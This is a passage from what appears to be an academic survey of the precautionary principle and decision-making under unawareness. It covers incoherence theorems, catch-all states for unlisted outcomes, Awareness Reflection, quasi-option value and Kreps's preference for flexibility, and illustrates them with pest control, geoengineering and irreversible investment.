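She thinks a catastrophe is ten times as far below an ordinary harvest as an excellent harvest is above it. Each step down the table raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and the chance of an excellent harvest by 20 points, so she accepts every step. Since her preferences are transitive, she must find the highest dose at least as good as the lowest. But if "sufficiently more likely" means more likely by three points or more, precaution requires her to prefer the lowest dose to the highest, which contradicts that ranking.

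She could avoid the contradiction by refusing one of the steps, but each adds too little danger to trigger the precautionary condition, so the condition gives her no reason to refuse any of them. She could also hold that acceptable increases in danger shrink as the danger grows and so never add up to three points, but Stefánsson's proof assumes that they eventually add up to a large enough difference.

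In Stefánsson's second formulation, the decision-maker prefers an option whose likelihood of catastrophe is below a fixed threshold to one above it, however small the difference between them. Her preferences can then be transitive, but she can no longer divide a large decision into smaller ones. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each of two unrelated chemicals has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. She may approve either chemical if she considers it alone. Together they bring the chance to nearly 6%, so the same rule can require her to reject the pair, even though the chemicals do not interact. Stefánsson points out that she would have to consider at once every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval.

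### Whether weaker assumptions help

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects Peterson's conclusion on three grounds. One is that the theorem misrepresents precaution by formalizing it as a comparison of only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that one plan kills the team in a single state of the world with a probability of 20%, and the other kills it in five different states with a probability of 8% each. The second plan is twice as dangerous, but comparing 20% with 8% would lead us to choose it. Stefánsson replies that states with identical outcomes should count as one, which resolves this example. He admits that the problem returns when the fatal outcomes differ, and he confines the condition to choices in which each option has only one fatal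 outcome.

Boyer-Kassem's more fundamental objection is to the Archimedean condition, which assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for the risk of even a very bad outcome. Precaution, as Peterson himself describes it, rejects that assumption for some outcomes, so it is unsurprising that the two contradict each other. More generally, Boyer-Kassem doubts that people can weigh deaths, money and damaged ecosystems on one scale.

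Peterson suggested in reply that his theorem could be extended to values that people cannot compare. Boyer-Kassem doubted this, but Stewart (2024) has since done it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Stewart assumes only that a decision-maker can identify which of her available options are acceptable, not that she can rank them all or say which of any two events is more likely. If she cannot compare two options, she may find both acceptable without thinking them equally good.

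Writing C for the set of acceptable options, his two conditions are roughly these:

*Precaution: if L(Y) ≫ L(X), then Y is not in C({X, Y}).*

*Trade-off: there is at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes for which L(Y) ≫ L(X), and yet Y is in C({X, Y}).*

The weaker conditions contradict each other directly, even without total order, dominance, or the requirement that a benefit exactly balance a danger. Weakening Peterson's assumptions about uncertainty and preference therefore does not make the precautionary principle coherent.

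Stewart's proof is so short because its second condition nearly denies the first. Precaution rules out every trade of a certain kind, and the trade-off condition requires one of them to be acceptable. The trade-off condition is also stronger than Stefánsson's version in one respect, since the regulator in the pesticide example accepts only small increases in danger, whereas Stewart's decision-maker must accept a "sufficient" one outright. Someone who rejects all such trades can read the theorem as an accurate description of her view.

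Few defenders want to be so strict. Daniel Steel, who defends precaution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), accepts some trade-offs. He rejected Peterson's Archimedean condition because it requires an exact balance, which he thinks nobody can find without numbers. Someone who knows only that the evidence for a catastrophe is "minimal" or "strong" can't say precisely how much better a harvest must be to offset a move from one to the other. Stefánsson's "at least" condition avoids this objection, since a person can be sure that a benefit is large enough without knowing where the balance lies. Steel has told Stefánsson that he thinks the results show which standard principles a defender of precaution must give up.

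Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in order. The decision-maker first keeps the options that maximise expected utility on at least one probability assignment she regards as permissible. Among these, she chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Suppose the conservationist thinks the moth has between a 1% and a 20% chance of becoming a pest. With the utilities used earlier, releasing it is worth about 78 at 1% and −129 at 20%, against 0 for uprooting by hand. Each option is best on some permissible assignment, so both pass the first stage. The second stage favours uprooting by hand, because its minimum is 0 rather than −129. Other philosophers, including Steel in joint work with Paul Bartha, reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first, but both approaches assume that the conservationist has already thought of the possibility that the moth becomes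 a pest.

### Consistency and the secure option

Steel answers Sunstein with a requirement he calls proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency favours the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

To apply consistency, she has to state what kind of harm triggers the rule and how much evidence it needs. One version that Steel considers restricts an activity if it could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. If the conservationist can describe how the moth might destroy a region's crops, this version requires her to restrict the release. She then asks whether uprooting the cactus by hand could plausibly cause a catastrophe too. If not, she can act on the rule. If it could, this version cannot justify the precaution, and she needs a version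 with a different trigger.

This is a good reply to the charge that precaution must always forbid everything. It applies the same standard to both sides, which Sunstein accuses people of failing to do. It may not give an answer in every case, and because it requires a plausible mechanism, it covers only harms that somebody can describe.

Grant and Quiggin restrict precaution to cases with a secure option. This removes the deadlock by definition, but it leaves open how often anyone has such an option.

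In an earlier paper on climate policy, *Complexity, Climate Change and the Precautionary Principle*, Quiggin observes that decision-makers often have to choose between courses of action that all involve change. He also argues that continuing a familiar course can have less predictable effects than adopting a new policy. If countries carried on with business as usual, carbon dioxide would reach levels far outside human experience, with effects on ecosystems that nobody could foresee. Precaution therefore favoured putting a price on emissions, a new policy whose effects economists could estimate with standard methods. Most of their estimates put the cost at 1% to 3% of economic output.

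The example shows that "secure" need not mean "unchanged", and that the label depends heavily on who applies it. Quiggin's policy required emissions to fall 60% below business as usual, and a critic could say that nobody had experience of an economy changing on that scale either. To settle the matter, Quiggin and the critic would have to compare how well people understood the two options, but neither can inspect the possibilities that nobody has listed.

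### When the harms are unlisted on both sides

Finally, Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's theorem requires a known set of outcomes. He cites the policy researchers Andy Stirling and David Gee, who think precaution matters most when people cannot list the possible outcomes. Their examples include the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans. Stefánsson agrees that the framework does not model conscious unawareness, but adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for it.

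The outcomes in Stewart's theorems can be provisional or poorly specified, and he doubts that precaution has any interesting use without some specification of them. A decision-maker could perhaps include "some disaster I have not thought of" as an outcome. The theorems would then apply if she could also say which option made it more likely. People sometimes make such judgements. In one of Stefánsson's examples, a planner thinks that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth makes an unforeseen harm more likely because the technique is so novel. If she wants to avoid that harm whenever it is sufficiently more likely, but will accept small increases in its likelihood in return for ordinary benefits, she is in the same position as the pesticide regulator.

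If a decision-maker cannot compare how likely her options are to end in a disaster she has not listed, the theorems do not apply. She also cannot follow a rule that tells her to choose the option less likely to end in such a disaster. The theorems do not refute a precautionary rule for incomplete lists, but they do not support one either.

The Strong Form avoids the contradiction because it excludes any option open to a bad surprise, whatever the benefit. Under this rule, ordinary goods can never justify a chance of unlisted disaster, so the rule does not need an Archimedean condition. But this makes it absolutist, which Steel and most other defenders want to avoid.

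Sunstein's objection, unlike Peterson's theorems, extends easily to unlisted harms. The conservationist suspects that releasing the moth could go wrong in ways she has not imagined, but so could leaving the cactus to spread. If she excludes every option that could bring a bad surprise, she may have none left.

She might instead try to weigh the surprises. Let *u*ᵣ be the average value of everything unlisted that could follow from releasing the moth, good and bad together, and let *u*ₖ be the same for keeping it in its cage. Releasing it is worth 89 + *u*ᵣ, and keeping it is worth *u*ₖ. If she has no more reason to fear one set of surprises than the other, and so treats *u*ᵣ and *u*ₖ as equal, they cancel out. Releasing the moth is then better by 89, the same result as under the naive rule. To justify keeping it as a precaution, the surprises from a release must be worse than those from the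 cage by more than 89, and she can't conclude that merely from suspecting that her list is incomplete.

### What could justify an asymmetry

One reason to treat the two options differently is that people have experience with the present arrangement. If they have uprooted the cactus by hand for thirty years, they have probably already seen many of the surprises this work could bring, while nobody has that much experience with the moth. This difference is real, but it weakens as conditions change. The cactus covers more land each year, so the next decade of uprooting by hand will not be quite like the last.

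A regulator may also have a reason for precaution that depends on people's incentives rather than on nature. Grant and Quiggin extend their model to a developer who proposes a project and keeps the benefit, while any damage falls on the public. On the earlier figures for the mine, the developer receives 10 without a study if the regulator approves unstudied mines, and so has no reason to pay for one. If the regulator rejects unstudied mines, the developer gets nothing without a study, but commissioning one is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7 to him on the true probabilities. So placing the burden of proof on the developer gets the hazard investigated. The regulator has less need for a similar rule about the harms of refusing, because the developer already has a strong reason to point them out. This argument supports demanding a study when one could find the hazard. It is a much weaker reason for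 refusing a project that no feasible study could clear.

Some people would add the moral reason that a government is more responsible for a plague it releases than for one it fails to stop. On that view, the two harms could deserve different treatment even if they were equally likely and equally large. But somebody who cares only about what happens to the plants will not accept this claim about responsibility.

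Favourable surprises make the asymmetry harder to defend. The moth might control a second weed that the conservationist has never connected with it. Similarly, the builders of Iceland's first hydropower plant could not have known that it would benefit the climate. Such benefits belong in *u*ᵣ alongside the harms, but the Strong Form leaves them out. A person who counts only the bad surprises is being selective about unlisted possibilities, as Sunstein says people are about listed ones.

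She would need grounds to think that good surprises are rarer or smaller than bad ones to leave them out fairly. Quiggin says this is true of some systems, which he calls domains of unfavourable surprises, and he thinks environmental health is typically one of them, though he gives little argument for this. One argument for it is that plants, animals and farmers have adapted to how an ecosystem works now, so an unplanned change is more likely to harm them than to help them. That is a reason to fear for the native plants the moth has not yet reached, but the argument is much weaker on land where the cactus has already crowded everything else out.

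## Giving the unknown a probability and a value

Steele and Stefánsson propose a way for a decision-maker who suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete to weigh unlisted surprises against known benefits. She adds a column to her table for whatever is missing, gives it a probability, gives each option a value in it, and calculates expected utility as usual. If the surprises look bad enough for one option, she will reject it without needing a separate precautionary rule. Her reason for caution is then part of her own model, which Grant and Quiggin found could not include it.

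### A column for what is missing

Steele and Stefánsson label the column "??" and call it a subjective catch-all. It covers only the possibilities that the decision-maker suspects she has left out and might later be able to describe, so someone who suspects no omissions has no such column.

On de Canson's account, people need the catch-all column more often than that. A person should include it whenever she can't describe everything she takes to be possible, even if she isn't thinking about the gap at the time. De Canson also sees nothing odd in being more or less confident of something one can't describe. Many scientists, for example, believe that nobody has yet formulated the correct theory of whatever they study, without knowing what that theory is.

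A planner may also suspect that an event on her list, such as "severe smog", could bring other effects she can't name. Steele and Stefánsson let her split the event into severe smog with everything else as before, and severe smog with something else changed. The second part is a catch-all inside a listed event, and she can value it separately. This doesn't work if she suspects that every event on her list divides in some way she has never thought of, because then she has no fully described part to compare with the rest.

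### Cooling the planet with reflected sunlight

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar radiation management, a form of geoengineering in which aircraft or other devices would release particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. The idea comes partly from large volcanic eruptions, which have a similar effect. When they wrote in 2021, nobody had tried it at anything near the scale needed to counter climate change, and the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative conceded that most of the side effects were unknown.

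Their policymaker would prefer to deploy the particles if any of the events on her list came about, yet she may still refuse because of the "??" column. They give no figures, so suppose that deployment is better than holding back by 5 units on average if one of the listed events happens. Let *q* be her credence (her degree of confidence) that something unlisted will happen instead, and let *v* be how much better or worse deployment would then be than holding back. The overall advantage of deployment is

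(1 − *q*) × 5 + *q* × *v*

This is negative, and she should refuse, when *v* is below −5(1 − *q*)/*q*.

| Credence in the catch-all | Deployment loses if the catch-all is worse than |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | −20 |
| 0.10 | −45 |
| 0.01 | −495 |

So the decision depends on two numbers, and she has little evidence for either. If she puts *v* at −50, she should refuse at a credence of 10% but deploy at 9%, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show which credence is right. A guess about something nobody has described matters more to her decision than the figure of 5, which may rest on years of climate modelling.

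The catch-all does not always favour caution. People go to film festivals partly in the hope of discovering a genre they have never heard of, so for them the unknown has a positive value. For the policymaker, *v* is the difference in value between deploying and holding back, and a warming planet can bring surprises too. Suppose the unlisted effects would be worth −300 if she deployed and −270 if she held back. Then *v* is only −30, and at a credence of 10% she should deploy, even though she expects the surprises of deployment to be terrible.

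### What choices reveal about the unknown

A critic may wonder whether these numbers mean anything. Decision theorists usually give meaning to probabilities and utilities by linking them to choices, and a person can't choose between outcomes she has never thought of.

Steele and Stefánsson reply that her other choices reveal something about her attitude. Suppose the policymaker would deploy given any of the listed events but refuses all things considered. If her preferences are otherwise consistent, she must be treating the catch-all as bad enough to outweigh the listed events. With the figures above, an observer could infer that *q* × *v* is below −5(1 − *q*), but not whether she thinks a surprise is likely and fairly bad or unlikely and extremely bad.

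In *Awareness of unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2017) separate the probability of the unknown from its value. Their theory starts with a set of actions and a set of known consequences, then adds one more consequence, "none of the above", which may stand for one undiscovered thing, many, or none. Each state of the world assigns a consequence to every action. In their example, a patient must choose between an old medicine and a new one, and each may succeed, fail or do something nobody has listed. That makes nine states, and she can fully describe only the four in which each medicine either succeeds or fails.

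An observer can find the probability a person gives to unlisted effects of two medicines by offering her a prize she understands. If she is indifferent between winning it when neither medicine has an unlisted effect and winning it in a lottery with a 90% chance, she gives a 10% probability to at least one medicine having an unlisted effect.

Her choice of medicine shows how she values an unlisted result. Suppose she thinks the old medicine, after years of use, has no unlisted results, and gives it a 70% chance of success. She gives the new one a 75% chance of success, a 15% chance of failure and a 10% chance of an unlisted result. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, the old medicine is worth 70 and the new one is worth 75 plus a tenth of the value of the unlisted result. If she would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one, she must value the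 unlisted result at less than −50. Karni and Vierø treat this pattern as a sign that she is aware of her own unawareness, since she would have no reason for it if she had only success and failure in mind.

Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's preferences satisfy seven conditions, she acts as though she were maximising expected utility using a single set of probabilities and a "utility of the unknown". Most of the conditions closely resemble the standard ones. One condition specific to their theory is that her ranking of what she would receive if something unlisted turned up must not depend on what she would receive otherwise. They also limit the bets she can consider. "None of the above" can be a prize only in states where something new turns up, because nobody could give it to her in the other states.

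The theory gives "none of the above" the same utility whichever action leads to it, so the patient can think that the new medicine is more likely to surprise her, but not that its surprises would be worse. This restriction matters for geoengineering, and Steele and Stefánsson's table avoids it by having a separate cell for each option. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the theory to decisions with long time horizons, which a policymaker planning decades of deployment would need.

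Karni and Vierø describe the utility of the unknown as a measure of fear or excitement. Two patients with the same medical knowledge could value it at −50 and +20, and both could satisfy all seven conditions. An observer who knows these values can predict which medicine each patient will take, but cannot tell from them which patient's attitude is justified.

### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson add a constraint for people who expect to become aware of more possibilities. They call it Awareness Reflection, and it requires a person's present credence in any proposition to equal the credence she expects to have once she is more aware. In symbols, if *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the sets of credences she might come to have, then

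*P*(*A*) = Σ *P*(she comes to have *P*ᵢ) × *P*ᵢ(*A*)

In their example, a person is deciding whether to go to the beach. She has a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some other weather that she hasn't thought of (it is mist). She may expect her credence in sun to change when she thinks of it. If she finds it equally likely that it will rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.2, the average is 0.4, which equals her current credence and so satisfies the rule. If the average were 0.3, she should lower her credence now. She expects her future self to be as rational and well informed as she is, and aware of more possibilities, so she has no good reason to disagree with that future self.

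Steele and Stefánsson support this with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who breaks the rule will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence in sun will be 0.4 once she is more aware. Her present credence in sun, conditional on this happening, is 0.6, but under the rule it should be 0.4. A bookmaker offers her three bets at prices she considers fair.

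| She bets that | Price | Payout if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence becomes 0.4 and it is sunny | 0.30 | 1 |
| Her credence does not become 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Her credence becomes 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

She pays 0.70 in all. If her credence does not become 0.4, she collects 0.60 and has lost 0.10. If it does, she collects 0.20 from the third bet, and the bookmaker then offers her 0.40 for a bet that pays him 1 if it is sunny. She now thinks that price is fair and accepts. If it is sunny, her winnings from the first bet cover what she owes him, and if it isn't, neither bet pays. Either way she has received 0.60 in total and lost 0.10.

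The rule applies only if she expects nothing but her awareness to change, so she need not defer to a future self who has taken mind-altering drugs or whose whole outlook has been transformed by an experience. She also needs definite views about what her future credences might be. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that many people will not have such views, and without them the bookmaker cannot set his prices.

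Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar rule for preferences. If a policymaker predicts that she would oppose deploying planetary-scale geoengineering once she was more aware, and that nothing else about her would have changed, she should not favour it now. Otherwise she would be willing to pay to stop her more aware self from changing course, which seems irrational. But they suggest that geoengineering on this scale might itself transform the global community's values. In that case the rule would not apply to geoengineering, where a policymaker would most like to have it.

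Even where it applies, Awareness Reflection does little to settle the catch-all's probability or value. A policymaker with a credence of 0.10 in the catch-all satisfies it if she expects research to move her credence to 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability. A colleague with a credence of 0.01 also satisfies it if he expects his later credence to average 0.01. If *v* is −100, she should refuse to deploy and he should go ahead, although both are consistent.

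### Evidence from earlier technologies

The numbers therefore need supporting evidence. Steele and Stefánsson think a policymaker can find some in the history of technology. She may give the catch-all a negative value because major technological changes have often disrupted natural and social systems in harmful ways that nobody foresaw. She would be reasoning from what she already knows, as she does about the events on her list.

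Other writers think the unknown needs special treatment. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can value experiences they have never had, except for the value of discovery itself. Steele and Stefánsson read Karni and Vierø similarly, as holding that the value of a catch-all reflects how much a person likes surprises. They accept that this taste may matter when someone chooses an arts festival. But it would be a strange basis for a decision about putting particles into the stratosphere, where the person deciding wants to know how much harm they might do, and the appeal to history is an improvement on this point.

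Grant and Quiggin start from the same kind of experience but deny that it gives a well-defined probability. They therefore keep their heuristics separate from the calculation, whereas Steele and Stefánsson include everything in it.

Grant and Quiggin's position looks too strong if it means that history has no bearing on the probability. Someone who knows how often new technologies have had unforeseen effects has good reason to think a credence of one in a billion is too low. But she needs more than that to decide about deployment, and history is much less helpful there. If she lists twenty large technologies and finds that two had serious harmful effects nobody foresaw, this suggests a credence of 0.10. If she counts only the four that altered the atmosphere, and both of the harmful ones are among them, it suggests 0.50. The threshold for *v* is −45 on the first count and −5 on the second,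 and she cannot learn from the history which technologies resemble this one.

She would also have to include good surprises in the average. Steele and Stefánsson mention the scientists who first sent information between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, when few people could foresee that everyone would one day carry a computer in their pocket. Many would call that a benefit. Estimating the size of surprises is harder still, because one extreme case can dominate the average. If nineteen surprises in twenty each do 10 units of harm and the twentieth does 2,000, the average value is about −110. A historian whose sample missed the twentieth would estimate −10, and at a credence of 0.10 this difference would reverse the decision.

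### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Critics can therefore call precise values for the catch-all arbitrary. Steele and Stefánsson themselves mention the related worry that a model of limited awareness has too many free variables, which no observation could settle even in principle. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer but point out that standard decision theory has the same problem. Leonard Savage's version, for example, assumes that people have preferences between options they believe to be impossible, and no experiment could reveal those preferences.

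Steele and Stefánsson have a better reply to the complaint that "something I haven't thought of" is too vague to have a probability, which is that ordinary states are vague too. A commuter deciding whether to cycle or drive may consider the possibility of "some unusual road incident" without asking whether it would be a collision or magpies swooping at cyclists. She can still give it a probability and prefer to drive because of it. They conclude that a catch-all differs from an ordinary state only in how abstract it is, though they see different reasons for the abstraction. The commuter leaves out details she thinks don't matter, while the policymaker leaves out things that may matter a great deal because she doesn't know what they are.

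The reply succeeds against the charge of vagueness, but the commuter also has experience that the policymaker lacks. She has cycled to work hundreds of times and knows roughly how often something odd happens and how bad it tends to be. A builder who adds a tenth to every estimate for problems he hasn't thought of is in the same position, and his catch-all is as defensible as any other figure in the estimate. Abstract states can therefore have well-supported probabilities, but when nobody has used a technology at full scale, there are no past cases to support one.

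A defender could answer that the policymaker relies on these numbers even if she doesn't state them. If she turns down deployment despite its known advantage, she is acting as if *q* × *v* were below −5(1 − *q*), whether she calls this a calculation or a precautionary rule. Writing the figures down lets other people challenge them, which is a good reason to use a catch-all in public decisions. But writing them down does not justify the refusal. If her only ground for the figures is that she feels she should refuse, she cannot cite them as her reason for refusing.

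### Ranges instead of single numbers

A decision-maker might be more honest to use imprecise probabilities, giving a range wherever her evidence does not support a single number. Steele and Stefánsson assume precise credences for simplicity and allow that her estimate of expected utility may be rough. Karni and Vierø point to two other theories, one by Walker and Dietz and one by Kochov, of how people choose when they suspect that their view is incomplete. Neither theory represents a person's beliefs with a single set of probabilities. Kochov's decision-maker has many sets and updates them as her picture of the world becomes more precise.

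Firm bounds on both the probability and the damage can be enough for a decision, as in the moth case. But if *q* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20 and *v* anywhere from −100 to +20, the advantage could be anywhere from −16 to 8, and she can no longer use the calculation to decide what to do. Some sceptics believe that nearly all comparisons of long-run consequences are inconclusive in this way.

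Dislike of uncertainty could also make the policymaker cautious when her average estimate does not. Steele and Stefánsson's beachgoer thinks sun and cloud equally likely, but is certain she will later think one of them three times as likely as the other. If she dislikes that prospect, she may stay at home as though she already expected cloud, without violating Awareness Reflection. The policymaker could likewise hold back because her estimates might change so much.

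But if she adopts a cautious rule for ranges, such as choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, she must also put a range on the unforeseen consequences of not deploying. If the lowest plausible expected utility of continued warming is below that of putting particles in the stratosphere, then under this rule she should deploy them.

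## Keeping choices reversible

A policymaker who cannot defend any numerical estimate of unforeseen consequences may still be able to choose an option she can reverse. If a bad surprise occurs, she can then change course without having predicted it. Economists have had a formal argument for keeping choices reversible since the 1970s, but they developed it for cases where the decision-maker already knows what she might learn, so applying it to surprises requires a further premise.

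### The value of waiting for news

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, responded to a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers consider someone who must decide whether to make an irreversible investment now, although she will know more about its benefits later. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, credit both papers with establishing that the prospect of learning can justify delay even when waiting is costly. Henry also showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with the average benefit will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk.

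Suppose a planner is considering a plant that would yield 3 in each of two periods. The plant has a 0.3 chance of also causing a loss of 20 in the second period, and she will learn at the end of the first period whether the loss is coming. She can build a permanent plant, wait until she knows before building, or build a version that she can remove at a cost of 1 before the loss occurs. The numbers are illustrative.

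| Option | Loss is coming (0.3) | No loss is coming (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a permanent plant | 3 + 3 − 20 = −14 | 6 | 0 |
| Wait, then build only if it is safe | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Build a removable plant | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 | 4.8 |

Waiting is better than building the permanent plant because she can use the news. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it exactly:

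quasi-option value = value of waiting if news will come − value of waiting if it will not

Without news, a plant built in the second period would be worth 3 − 0.3 × 20 = −3, so the planner would never build it and waiting would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 2.1. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a correction, like a tax on irreversible building. A planner who forgets that she will learn something values the permanent plant and waiting equally, at 0. If she subtracts 2.1 from the plant's value, she correctly chooses to wait.

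Quasi-option value is never negative, because she can always ignore the news, but it can be too small to justify waiting. If the possible loss were 8 instead of 20, waiting would be worth 2.1 with the news and 0.6 without it, so the quasi-option value would still be 1.5. But the permanent plant would be worth 3.6, so she should build it at once. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher say that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which people should then weigh against its costs in the usual way.

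The argument depends on learning as much as on irreversibility. The OECD treats the chance to gather new information as a separate requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the planner would learn nothing by waiting, the two terms in the definition are equal and the quasi-option value is zero, even if the plant is permanent.

Sometimes people can learn about a development only by going ahead with it. The economist A. Myrick Freeman raised this point against Arrow and Fisher, and it applies to oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but they reply that in most environmental decisions the main uncertainty is about the harm from development or the benefits of preservation. Researchers can study these without going ahead with the development, for example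 by testing a forest's plants for medicinal uses.

If the planner could discover the hazard only by running a plant, waiting would be worth nothing, but the removable plant would still be worth 4.8. Reversibility is therefore a different policy from delay, and it can be worth paying for even when delay is useless.

### When the choice is a matter of degree

Unlike the planner, who either builds or doesn't, a country can choose how much carbon dioxide to emit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when people can choose among many levels of development.

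Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when the prospect of learning should make a society more careful. In their model, people consume a good over two periods, and it may turn out to be toxic. The damage comes in the second period and depends on total consumption, minus whatever has decayed. They compare two societies that face the same initial risk, only one of which expects better research before the second period, and ask whether that society should consume less now than the other.

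Better research gives it a reason to relax. It will be able to match its later consumption to the true danger, so it expects to be better off and has less need to save for the future. But it also has a reason for restraint, because its later consumption will now swing with the news, and people who face a more variable future often want more in reserve. The balance depends on the society's utility function, *v*. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, Gollier and colleagues conclude that better information reduces present consumption if and only if

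*P* ≥ 2*A*

This is a demanding condition. In one common family of utility functions, *A* is γ/*x* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*x*, where *x* is consumption and γ is a constant called relative risk aversion. The condition then holds only if γ is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

The condition applies even if people can undo the damage. Gollier and colleagues add irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This gives a society that may later receive terrible news a further reason to consume less, since it might then want to reduce the stock and be unable to. When *P* is at least 2*A*, this effect reinforces the one that exists without irreversibility. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, going from no information to the most they considered cut present consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility and to less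 than 2 with it. With γ = 2 and irreversibility, extra information lowered consumption at some points and raised it at others.

Narain and colleagues think economists have drawn too pessimistic a lesson from such results. They argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a society that doesn't meet it may still have reason to keep its options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* supports this view, except when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The effect holds whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. Even on this reading, a general rule in favour of reversibility leaves out the details of the choice that determine whether learning calls for restraint.

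### News that nobody foresaw

Now suppose the planner has never thought of the hazard. In her model, the permanent plant is worth 6. Waiting is worth 3 whether or not she learns anything, because she would build in the second period either way. The quasi-option value is therefore zero. The removable plant also seems to be worth 6, since she sees no reason to remove it. If it cost 0.5 more to build, she would choose the permanent plant, although the true expected value is 4.3 for the removable plant and 0 for the permanent one.

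The standard theorems cannot correct this mistake. Gollier and colleagues assume that the decision-maker assigns a probability to every state at the start and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule can raise or lower the probability of a listed hazard, but it cannot add a hazard to the list. Flexibility is valuable in such a model because the decision-maker has planned how to respond to each piece of evidence she might receive, and she has no plan for evidence she has not imagined.

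The same difficulty affects the theory of contracts. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, note that short contracts have an advantage because people can anticipate the near future better than the distant future. If the parties simply gave distant events a probability of zero, they would see no drawback in a long contract that left those events out, so a short contract would not have this advantage for them. Dekel and colleagues add that people leave constitutions vague so that later generations can adapt them. These practices suggest that people value flexibility for reasons they cannot list, though they don't show that people are right to value it.

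The planner could include her suspicion in the calculation with a catch-all. Let *q* be the chance of an unlisted hazard that would do 20 units of damage in the second period, *r* the chance that she would notice it in time, and *k* the extra cost of making the plant removable. If she is warned in time, removing the plant saves her 20 but costs her 1 and the second period's yield of 3, so she gains 16. The removable plant is therefore better than the permanent one if

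16 × *q* × *r* > *k*

If *k* is 0.5, *q* × *r* has to be above about 3% to justify reversibility. A 10% chance of a hazard is enough if she would notice it in time in slightly more than three out of ten cases. Delay requires a much stronger suspicion than cheap reversibility does, because she is certain to lose the first period's yield. If the permanent plant is worth building at all, waiting is better only when 17 × *q* × *r* is above 3, so *q* × *r* has to be above about 18%.

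She still needs a reason to accept the further premise that *r* is not close to zero. Past surprises suggest that she will become aware of more possibilities over time, but she needs the narrower claim that she will become aware of the hazard before it does its damage. Every discovery like the leak at the mine is evidence that surprises happen, but also that warnings come too late. The fallback option that Grant and Quiggin describe needs the same premise.

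Her record of past surprises can therefore help her if she sorts it by how early she noticed each problem. If she noticed most of the unlisted problems while they were still small, she has good reason to pay extra for a removable plant. If she learned of most of them only from the damage, she would do better to spend the money on monitoring or to reject the plant.

### Wanting flexibility without a list

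Another way to supply the missing premise is to start from the desire for flexibility, as the economist David Kreps did in a 1979 theory about choosing between sets of options, which he called menus. Suppose someone must choose now which menu she will order from at a dinner several months away. If she knew exactly what she would want, a menu with only that dish would be as good as one with more dishes. So if she prefers a menu with fish and lamb to a menu with either dish alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

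Kreps proved that if a person's preferences between menus satisfy some mild conditions, she acts as though she had a list *S* of possible future tastes and valued a menu *x* by

*V*(*x*) = Σ max *U*(*b*, *s*)

For each taste *s* in *S*, she finds the value of the dish *b* on the menu that she would like best, and she adds up these values. She does not have to say what would cause each taste, such as an allergy or a heatwave. In 1992, Kreps reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies. On this reading, a planner who leaves a valley undeveloped is choosing a longer menu, and her preference for it shows that she expects something to affect what she will want to do there.

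Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, found that the list of possible future tastes in Kreps's theory can be highly indeterminate. For example, if someone prefers longer menus, her choices fit a list on which she always has one favourite dish and is indifferent between the others, but they equally fit a list on which she always ranks all the dishes strictly. Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries, such as an even chance of fish or lamb. Adding a particular lottery to a menu can be worthless on one list and valuable on the other, so her choices between menus can be used to tell which list fits her. They prove that the list is essentially unique if her future tastes obey expected utility theory, and they use its size to measure her uncertainty about the future.

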